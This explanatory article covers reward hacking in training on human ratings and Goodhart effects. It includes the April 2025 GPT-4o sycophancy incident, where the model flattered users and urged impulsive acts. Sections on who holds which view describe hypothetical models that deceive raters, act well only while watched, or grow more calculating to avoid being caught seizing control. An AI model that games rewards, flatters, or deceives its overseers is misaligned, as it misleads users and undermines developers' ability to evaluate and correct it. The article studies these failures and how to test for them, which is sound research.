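# Regressional and adversarial Goodhart effects in training AI on human ratings

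## Training on human ratings and the ways a stand-in measure fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its output. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This method turned raw language models into assistants that follow instructions. One known weakness is that it rewards approval, and an answer can win approval it doesn't deserve, for instance because it sounds more certain than the evidence warrants or because the rater had no time to find an error in it. Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

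### The training pipeline

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing agents on tasks, such as a backflip, that a person can recognise when done well but cannot easily write down as a formula. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can need thousands of hours of experience, so asking a person to score every attempt would have taken far too much time. Instead, they showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a model to the choices and used that model to calculate the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison.

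*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model could already answer questions tolerably well, and it was the starting point for three further steps.

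1. The contractors collected ratings. They read several answers to the same prompt and ranked them, for about 33,000 prompts in all.
2. The researchers trained a *reward model* on those rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and it stands in for the human rater from then on.
3. They optimized the *policy* against the reward model. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a distribution over the answers it might give to each prompt. An algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) drew answers to about 31,000 prompts, scored them with the reward model, and shifted the policy in small steps towards whatever scored well. This step used no human labels.

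Only the differences between a reward model's scores have a definite meaning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) write the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean even odds. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

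Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion. A developer can repeat the cycle by gathering comparisons of the new policy's answers, training a new reward model and optimizing again, but Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet gone through step 3. They note that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers.

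### Three measures of one answer

The pipeline involves three measures that are easy to confuse. *True quality* is what the developer wants from an answer, such as correctness, whether or not a rater can see it. The *human rating* is a person's judgement of the answer, made with limited time, knowledge and attention. The *reward model's score* predicts that judgement. Of the three, step 3 uses only the score to train the policy.

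Suppose a tenant gives a model her twelve-page lease and asks whether she can leave early. The model answers that she can, with two months' notice, and cites clause 14. It then lists seven more clause numbers that have little to do with her question. But clause 14 gives that right only to the landlord.

A developer with a lawyer at hand would give this answer a 2 out of 10. The rater has four minutes and does not reach clause 14. She finds the answer clear but padded and gives it a 6. The reward model gives it the equivalent of a 9, because answers with many clause numbers usually won in the comparisons it was trained on. Four points of error arose because the rater could not check the answer, and three more because the reward model overvalued a feature that she had marked down. Training rewards the policy with the 9, so answers like this one become more common.

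Both gaps have appeared in practice. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, quote an earlier project that found "a mismatch" between the quality its researchers wanted and what its labellers judged. Those labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues coached their own labellers closely until the labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73%, so even the people who define true quality cannot judge it reliably by reading an answer.

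The same project shows the other gap, between rater and reward model, because the reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. Labellers made small edits that improved a summary, and the researchers checked whether fresh human evaluators and the reward model preferred the improved version. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the humans preferred it 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model 62.6%.

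A *proxy* is any measure that a developer optimizes in place of true quality, so human ratings and the reward model's scores are both proxies. An *exploit* is a type of answer that scores higher on the proxy than its true quality warrants. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from an online textbook on the method, lists long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than plainer ones, and repeated rare word fragments that happen to trigger quirks in the reward model. A hurried rater might fall for a long, confident answer, but the word fragments work only on the reward model.

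### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The best-known version of his law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why this happens. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) restated them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

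*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. Human ratings are noisy, and Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. If a hundred raters each rate one of a hundred answers, the top-rated answer is probably good, but its rater was probably also generous or distracted. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. If noise is the only problem, the highest-rated answer is still the best choice available.

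*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization produces unusual answers for which the proxy no longer tracks true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example. If longer answers were always better among those people rated, a reward model trained on them may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy will then write answers longer than any that people rated, and the extra text will add nothing. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, in which optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

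Gao and colleagues also use answer length to illustrate *causal Goodhart*, in which training raises the proxy through a feature that correlates with true quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long because they contain more. Raters reward the information, but the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy learns to pad. This differs from the extremal case, where more words do improve answers within the ordinary range, because here the information made the longer answers better and padding never helped. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of this effect, but reward models have since provided one.

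*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when an agent with a different goal acts on the proxy so that it stops tracking true quality. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height to a team that selects for tall players. With human ratings, the agent could be a model that has its own aim, understands that people are judging it, and gives them good answers only while they are judging. A misleading answer alone does not meet the definition. If a policy flatters raters merely because flattery scored well in training, that does not give it a separate goal, and its behaviour may be extremal or causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments, because they thought the models were too weak for such strategies.

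### Optimization pressure

All four effects depend on *optimization pressure*, or how hard training or selection pushes the proxy upward. The simplest way to apply it is *best-of-n selection*, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 there is no pressure, and raising n increases it. The method leaves the model unchanged, and it can compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that on WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser, best-of-64 selection beat the version trained by reinforcement learning.

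Because best-of-n only picks among answers that the policy would have given anyway, it should be fairly safe from causal Goodhart as Garrabrant defines it. He says that the effect disappears when one samples cases with a high proxy value and does not intervene to raise it. A long answer from an untouched policy is long for the usual reasons, so its length remains a clue to how much it contains. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and can add padding directly. (Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely and apply it to selection too.)

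To compare amounts of pressure, researchers commonly use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from those of the starting policy. For each answer the trained policy gives, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained policy's answers, measured in nats. It is zero for identical policies. If training limited a policy to the top 1% of its former range of answers but kept their relative probabilities the same, the divergence would be −ln(0.01), or about 4.6 nats.

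For best-of-n selection, the usual formula for the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 0.6 nats for best-of-4 and 3.2 for best-of-64, while 10 nats would take some 60,000 draws for every answer. Best-of-n is therefore impractical for heavy optimization, and developers turn to reinforcement learning. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound. It gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of the good output rises from one half towards 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For a language model writing long answers, each very improbable, the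 formula is close to the truth at moderate n.

KL divergence is a rough measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

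Stiennon and colleagues also use the probability ratio just described to restrain training, by subtracting a constant β times its logarithm from the reward. They do this to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Beirami and colleagues give the exact form of the ideal result of such training: the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the score. With β at 0.5, if one answer scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e^4, about 55. The factor is the same whether the two points came from better content or from a quirk of the reward model. A larger β therefore weakens the push towards exploits and the push towards real improvements equally.

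How much optimization pressure each effect needs is less clear. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that the four tend to appear in sequence as pressure increases, with regressional Goodhart first, then causal, extremal, and adversarial. They offer this only as a rough ordering and report no measurements for it. If they are right, a developer who finds a model sound under light pressure has learned little about how it will behave under heavy pressure. This matters most at *overoptimization*, the point where pushing the proxy further lowers true quality.

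Developers who find an exploit can correct the ratings, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Are the ways of fooling raters limited in number, so that repeating this process will eventually remove them all, or will further optimization keep finding new ones?

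## State what a fixable bug would look like

Software developers usually expect a fixed bug to stay fixed. They correct the faulty line and add a test that would catch the same fault if it came back. On the *bounded-defect view*, fooling raters is a similar problem, a limited set of training faults that developers can find through testing and remove. On the *adaptive-failure view*, continued or stronger optimization produces new exploits as developers close the known ones. Developers can fix any one exploit on either view, so a single successful fix doesn't show which view is right.

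The bounded-defect view depends on four conditions. The adaptive-failure view predicts that at least some of them fail as optimization continues.

1. Exploits are few. If so, teams that search separately should keep finding the same ones, and their combined list should soon stop growing. The opposed prediction is that a longer or harder search keeps adding new types.
2. Testers can recognize an exploit when they see one. A lawyer who reads clause 14 of the tenant's lease sees at once that the model got it wrong. The opposed prediction is that correction removes the exploits testers can recognize and leaves the ones that fool testers as well as raters.
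3. A fix removes the cause and not just one instance. Suppose a developer corrects the ratings of answers stuffed with irrelevant clause numbers. If the correction reached the cause, answers stuffed with irrelevant court cases should lose their advantage too. If it didn't, the policy will switch from clauses to cases.
4. Later training does not produce replacements. When the developer optimizes again, the old exploit should stay rare and no other should take its place. The opposed prediction is that some other undeserving type of answer becomes common.

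"Few" does not mean a fixed number. A thousand exploits would still be a bounded defect if developers could close them faster than new ones appeared. Recognizing exploits matters more than exactly how many there are, because testers who cannot recognize an exploit will find nothing whether or not it exists, and therefore cannot check any of the other conditions.

### Who holds each view

The writers whose positions are closest to these two views were mostly arguing about larger dangers, such as AI models seizing power, so only parts of their arguments apply to human ratings.

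In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to the bounded-defect view. They argue that AI resembles earlier technologies and that people can manage it in similar ways. They describe deception, where a model seems well behaved during evaluation and causes harm later, as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Safeguards outside the model can limit the damage if detection fails.

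They also expect crude failures to show up early. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. That fix works for failures people notice, but the rater who gave the lease answer a 6 didn't know the model had misread clause 14. A model that gives such answers could pass many low-stakes trials before anyone noticed the problem.

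Narayanan and Kapoor call training models to refuse harmful requests "extremely brittle" and doubt that anyone can fix this, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or for fraud. They would rely on defences that act after the model has written the email, such as email filters.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* deals more directly with how training works and puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) quotes several of its arguments. One is about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to improve its performance in training. The essay argues that gradient descent would make a model less likely to secretly plan to kill people, because it could turn the circuitry behind the plan into something that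 improves performance directly. Another argument is that developers can reset a model's memory and run the same experiment many times, so the model cannot adapt to the tests.

For rater-fooling, the argument about gradient descent holds only after someone corrects the ratings. Gradient descent weakens whatever lowers the model's reward, but an exploit raises it, so training strengthens the exploit until the ratings are corrected. The argument about repeated experiments supports the second condition. A tester can ask the same model about the same lease a thousand times in slightly different words and see when the answer changes. But the model's weights must stay fixed during the tests, and another round of training produces a different model. Byrnes raises a related objection that once a continuously learning system has read the morning newspaper, earlier experiments on it may no longer be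 valid. For future AI trained like present language models, he finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible, and the pessimistic ones too.

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, expects patching to work only for a time. *What failure looks like* (2019) distinguishes easy-to-measure goals from hard-to-measure ones. Trial and error can teach a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, since it is easy to see whether he did, but it cannot by itself teach a system to help Bob work out whether he *should*. Christiano expects people to cope "for a while" by noticing such problems, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Later, he thinks, the systems will become too complex to repair by reasoning about them, so people will look for repairs by trial and error too, again optimizing for something easy to measure. For example, police given a target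 of fewer complaints might end up suppressing complaints.

The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would do well on a test of whether it seems nice, because seeming nice is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce one.

Ajeya Cotra makes a similar argument about penalties in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, on human feedback across many tasks. Alex understands how its training works and knows that raters make systematic mistakes, so it can sometimes get more reward by deceiving them. If the company catches Alex trying to seize control, the obvious response is to give it a large negative reward. Cotra thinks this would probably make Alex "more patient and calculating",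 and therefore harder to catch next time. In terms of the four conditions, the replacement exploit would be a better-hidden version of the old one.

Cotra's conclusion depends on three assumptions: that the company builds the most powerful model it can, that human feedback is enough to make such a model, and that the company takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She says she makes the first and third assumptions to simplify the discussion, not because she believes them. She also grants that human feedback with obvious safety measures appears sufficient for "day-to-day" problems, such as prejudiced speech or encouraging addictive behaviour. Her view of these problems is closer to the bounded-defect view than her title suggests.

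Since Christiano and Cotra both expect early patches to work, a run of successful patches on easily checked tasks fits both views. The bounded-defect view would lose support if fixes failed more often as models became more capable or as tasks became harder for raters to check. In her *Appendices* to the same essay, Cotra describes evidence that would move her towards the bounded-defect view. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, choose a form of training that seems to reward using it, and predict that the model will not use it. Many correct predictions of this kind, across different domains, would probably change her views a lot. A version of this experiment for ratings would start with a model that can tell which errors a rater will miss. If training the model on that rater's judgements did not lead it to make more of those errors, the bounded-defect view would gain a good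 deal of support.

### Random faults and faults that someone searches for

A factory that tests 3,000 light bulbs and finds none faulty can expect few complaints, because its customers get bulbs from the same production line. In reliability testing like this, faults turn up at random, so a sample shows how common they are. Security testing is different because an attacker searches for the fault. A padlock that opens to one combination in 100,000 will probably survive a few thousand random tries, but a thief with time to try every combination will open it.

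Suppose that, whatever the prompt, a policy produces a certain exploit in 1 of every 100,000 answers. An auditor reads 3,000 answers. The probability that none of them contains the exploit is (1 − 1/100,000)^3,000, or about 0.97, so she will probably find nothing even if she would recognize the exploit immediately. She would need to read about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Her clean result is still useful as a reliability test because it rules out, with 95% confidence, any fault she can recognize that occurs in more than about 1 in 1,000 answers.

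Suppose that training makes this policy always produce the exploit, without changing the relative probabilities of the different answers that contain it. Each such answer is now 100,000 times as likely, so the trained policy is only ln(100,000), or about 11.5 nats, from the original. Best-of-n selection would need about 270,000 draws per answer to move that far, but reinforcement learning can do it.

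A small reward advantage can make a rare exploit common. With a KL penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose that β = 0.1, that the exploit appears in 1 of every 100,000 answers before training, and that all answers without it get the same score. If the exploit scores 1.15 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted 76% chance that raters prefer it, it will make up about half of the ideal policy's answers. With a two-point lead, it will make up nearly all of them.

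Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because it can only reinforce answers it draws. But a run that draws a million answers will come across this exploit about ten times, and each time the high score makes it more likely to appear again. Training therefore acts as a search for exploits even though nobody intends an attack. If the auditor checks the trained policy instead, she will see the exploit in every answer, but she will still have to recognize it.

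A developer can test the same model with both methods. One team reads random answers from the trained policy, and another searches for any answer whose score is too high. If the second team finds little that the first missed, that supports the bounded-defect view. A long list is harder to interpret, because a search can turn up oddities that training would never reach. An answer with a starting probability of e^(−100) is about 100 nats away, so with β at 0.1 it would need a score lead of about ten points to become common. The developer should therefore check how likely each exploit was under the starting policy before counting it against the bounded-defect view.

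*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares the search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, to the search for unreported software flaws. It also notes that the best way to deal with one class of software vulnerability is to use a different programming language, which prevents the whole class. Such a remedy would meet the third condition completely. A developer can do something similar for some answers, for example by having a program check the arithmetic, so that a confident tone no longer raises the score of a wrong sum.

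Most software patches are narrower and often stop only the attack that prompted them. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 known vulnerabilities in C/C++ and Java programs. One AI agent wrote a working exploit for each vulnerability, a second agent patched the program until the exploit failed, and the first agent then attacked the patched version. In 41% of runs, it found a different way to exploit the same vulnerability.

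One of their examples comes from plexus-utils, a software library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path began with the path of that folder. This stopped the reported attack. But if the folder was /tmp/x/target, an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder called /tmp/x/target_EVIL, because its path begins with the same characters. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by requiring a separator after the folder's name.

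The example gives some support to both views. The first patch looked complete and was not, but the second one blocked every neighbouring folder at once, because there is an exact rule for whether a file is inside a folder. Few qualities that developers want from an answer have a rule like that. Repeated attack and repair also helped across the whole study. Compared with patches written in a single pass, the share of separately prepared attacks that the final patches blocked rose from 78.1% to 84.7%. (These were attacks that the programs' official fixes also block.)

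Iranmanesh and colleagues tested a patch on different attacks from those that had guided its design. Tests of whether a model fools its raters need the same separation. If a developer corrects the ratings of answers padded with clause numbers and then tests the new model on more such answers, a good result shows only that the model has stopped using that trick.

### A closed pool and a pool that refills

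Suppose that training can reach 20 exploits in a model, and that in each round testers find half of those that remain and developers close them for good. If no new exploits appear, the testers find 10 in the first round, 5 in the second and 2 or 3 in the third. The bounded-defect view predicts a closed pool like this one.

Now suppose that retraining brings 10 new exploits within reach after every round. The testers find 10, leaving 10, and the 10 new ones bring the total back to 20. This repeats every round, so the total stays at 20 even though every fix works.

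The two cases are easy to tell apart as long as testers find the same share of the existing exploits in every round. That share may fall if the new exploits are harder to recognize than the old ones. For example, testers might find half of the exploits in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third.

| Round | Closed pool, half found | Refilling pool, half found | Refilling pool, share found halves each round |
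|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 present, 10 found | 20 present, 10 found | 20 present, 10 found |
| 2 | 10 present, 5 found | 20 present, 10 found | 20 present, 5 found |
| 3 | 5 present, 2 or 3 found | 20 present, 10 found | 25 present, 3 found |

In the last column, the testers' record looks almost the same as it would for a closed pool, even though the number of exploits has grown. A developer who knows only how many exploits the testers found could easily conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

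Developers can guard against this mistake by planting some exploits on purpose. If a developer plants 20 and the testers find 5 of them along with 5 real ones, the testers are probably finding about a quarter of what is there, which suggests about 20 real exploits in total. This estimate is likely to be too low, because the real exploits may include types that nobody has thought of and so could not have planted.

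Slow refilling is hard to detect for a different reason. If 4 new exploits appear each round and testers find half of those present, the counts run 10, 7, 5 or 6, and then drift down towards 4. Over two or three rounds, chance alone could make this look like a closed pool. The difference becomes clear later, when the count stops falling, but a steady count still doesn't show how many exploits remain. Testers who found only a tenth of the pool each round would also end up finding 4 a round, but with about 40 present.

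The testers also have to put the same effort into each round, or the number of exploits they find could rise or fall because of how hard they searched. If they search twice as long in the second round, for example, they may find more exploits even though fewer remain. They also need to decide in advance what counts as a new exploit. If one person counts clause padding and court-case padding as separate exploits and another counts them as one, the first will conclude that a new exploit replaced the old one, and the second that the fix didn't address the cause.

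Even clear evidence of refilling would not show which Goodhart effect was responsible. Further optimization might have led to more unusual answers, exploited another feature that raters associate with quality, or produced a model with its own reasons to deceive raters. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on language model evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing any of the four effects from symptoms alone. They ask for evidence of the mechanism. For adversarial Goodhart, that would require evidence that the model was pursuing a different goal, which a long list of exploits does not provide.

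### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so eager to please that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and came out soon after the withdrawal. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and described the training and testing in much more detail.

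GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which by then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It trained each update by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data.

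Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. An A/B test, which compared the responses of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the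 testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

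OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers who spend time talking to the model and, in some cases, to let volunteers try an update before release. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found the company's first account thin, but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage, with "an AI personality bug" in place of the outage.

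The comparison partly fits. OpenAI recognized the failure within days of the update's wide release, found a plausible cause and added a test for it, as one would expect on the bounded-defect view. OpenAI also already knew that sycophancy was a risk, so a suitable test might have caught the failure before launch.

But the A/B test could not have been that test, because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns to judge a model whose training had rewarded thumbs-up responses. If users approve of an answer because it flatters them, their approval counts in its favour in both training and testing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to quirks in the people who evaluate them, and the people in the test had much the same quirks as those whose feedback had shaped the model. The most useful warning came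 from experts who judged the model by their sense of how it ought to behave, not just by whether they liked it.

The case also gives little reason to think that OpenAI removed the cause. OpenAI said the main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, which suggests that the tendency existed before the update. Restoring the old version brought back the old balance of rewards. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced", but neither account gives a sycophancy score for either version, so they do not show how much sycophancy remained.

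The rollback also did not test whether a replacement would appear. OpenAI undid the extra training, whereas the fourth condition concerns what happens when a developer corrects the reward and trains again. To test this, OpenAI would have to keep user feedback in the reward, add its new penalty or test for flattery, and check whether the next model wins unearned approval in other ways. For example, the model might seem candid because it disagrees with users about small things, but still go along with them on important decisions. A test that counts how often the model agrees would then show an improvement.

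## Work out what rating noise alone would cause

Human ratings would contain errors even if no type of answer could reliably fool a rater. People get tired, misread sentences and grade more generously on some days than on others. These random errors are enough to cause regressional Goodhart, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### The calculation

Let X be an answer's true quality and Z the rater's error, so that the score is S = X + Z. Suppose that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and that Z is independent of X, so good and bad answers attract the same spread of errors. For normal variables, the expected value of X rises in a straight line as S rises, and the slope of that line is the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of S. Because Z is independent of X, the covariance is simply Var(X), while the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). Gao and colleagues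 give the full formula:

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

They also prove that it holds approximately when Z is not normal but always stays close to its mean.

Suppose that true quality X and rating noise Z both have a mean of zero, with variances of 1 and 0.5. The slope is 1/1.5, or two thirds, so an answer with a score of 3 has an expected true quality of 2 and an expected noise of 1. If two raters with independent errors score each answer and the developer averages their scores, the noise variance halves to 0.25. The slope rises to 1/1.25, or 0.8, and a score of 3 now implies an expected true quality of 2.4.

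That comparison makes the second rater look a little more useful than she is, because an average of 3 is rarer than a single rating of 3. A fairer comparison is to draw the same number of answers each time and keep the highest-scoring one.

| Answers drawn | Winner's score, one rater | Winner's true quality, one rater | Winner's true quality, two raters averaged | Winner's true quality, perfect ratings |
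|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 2.24 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 2.90 | 3.24 |

With one rater, the top answer's score overstates its quality by about 0.6 points at 10 draws and 1.3 points at 1,000. But the table shows that true quality also rises with the number of draws. The highest-scoring answer is still the best choice, and drawing more answers never lowers expected quality. A developer who knows the two variances can correct the overestimate by multiplying every score by two thirds, but this doesn't change the ranking.

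### Is noise a bug?

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional effect is not really Goodhart's law, because a noisy score is no worse a measure after selection than before. A higher score still means a better answer on average. The post considers the effect an unavoidable result of measuring badly, though it grants that people may underestimate how large the effect is at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant nevertheless call it the most fundamental of the four Goodhart effects.

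Noise doesn't fit the bounded-defect view or the adaptive-failure view very well. An exploit is a type of answer, but the answers that rate highest because of noise have no type in common. If the developer collected the ratings again, different answers would rate highest. Deleting the overrated top answer would not help, because the runner-up is probably overrated too. Better measurement is the only remedy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds of training also predicts that retraining on fresh labels would leave the regressional part of the problem unchanged.

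However, noise can look like a supply of new exploits. In the example above, answers with a score of 3 have an average true quality of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.58. About 96% of these answers are overrated, and 50% are overrated by more than a full point. Testers who examine top-scoring answers will therefore find overrated ones in every round, no matter how many exploits the developers have closed.

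To separate noise from exploits, a developer can have new raters score the winning answers. If noise causes all the overrating, answers that first scored 3 will average 2 the second time, and the new ratings will keep rising as selection gets stricter. An expert should also find the new ratings right on average in that case. If almost all the overrating disappears in the new ratings, there are few exploits to find, which favours the bounded-defect view. The adaptive-failure view gains support if the expert still finds overrated answers, and more kinds of them as pressure increases.

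### Errors that raters share

The expert is necessary because new raters may make the same mistakes as the old ones. Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs from person to person. Suppose half of the noise variance in the example, 0.25, comes from a taste that all raters share, and the other half from individual lapses. Averaging two raters' scores then lowers the noise variance to 0.375, and a score of 3 implies a true quality of about 2.2. With unlimited raters, the implied quality rises to 2.4, the same as with two raters whose errors are independent.

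This calculation still treats the shared error as unrelated to anything the policy can control. If all raters like a confident tone, the policy can adopt one in every answer, and the error becomes a bias that training can exploit. A thousand hurried raters would still give the wrong answer about the tenant's lease roughly a 6. Their close agreement would look like evidence of accuracy. (Experiments on human error can measure such biases by comparing raters with better-informed judges.)

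*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, applies the noise calculation to human ratings of plans for AI safety research. One reader commented that averaging enough independent evaluations would smooth out even very large errors, but that asking many people to rate independently doesn't make their errors independent.

Training a reward model on many people's ratings averages out some of their individual lapses. But if the trained model scores an answer wrongly, it gives that answer the same wrong score every time, so the policy has time to learn to exploit the error.

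### Rare but very large errors

The formula also depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose scores are perfect except that 1 answer in 1,000, chosen at random, gets 10 extra points. True quality again has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Expected true quality is 1.52 with best-of-10 selection and 2.27 with best-of-100, but it falls to 1.37 with best-of-1,000 and about 0.9 with best-of-3,000. With 3,000 draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one answer gets the bonus, and an answer with the bonus then wins whether or not it is good.

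With even more draws, quality begins to recover, because several answers have the bonus and the best of them wins. If the bonuses varied in size without limit, the answer with the largest bonus would tend to win instead, and quality might never recover.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A normal distribution is light-tailed. Of the values at least four standard deviations above its mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from fairly high quality combined with a fairly large error. The most likely cause is instead an enormous error on an ordinary answer when errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not.

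In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out how the goal changes as one keeps a smaller fraction of top scorers. They considered several distribution shapes and assumed that the error is independent of the goal. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when extra selection is useless and *strong* when it is harmful.

| True quality | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
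|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising, though its correlation with the score among top scorers slowly fades to zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Quality rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy-tailed) | Quality rises, then falls back to the level of unselected answers |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide to quality |
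| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The correlation between score and quality among top scorers turns negative |

The correlation is negative because a bad answer needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same cut-off, and with power-law noise, the larger the error an answer needs, the further it tends to overshoot. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, answers that pass a cut-off m score m + (m − g)/(β − 2) on average, where g is true quality and β describes how fast the noise's tail falls. With β at 3.5 and a cut-off of 4, passing answers of the best quality (g = 1) average 6, and those of the worst quality (g = 0) average 6.67.

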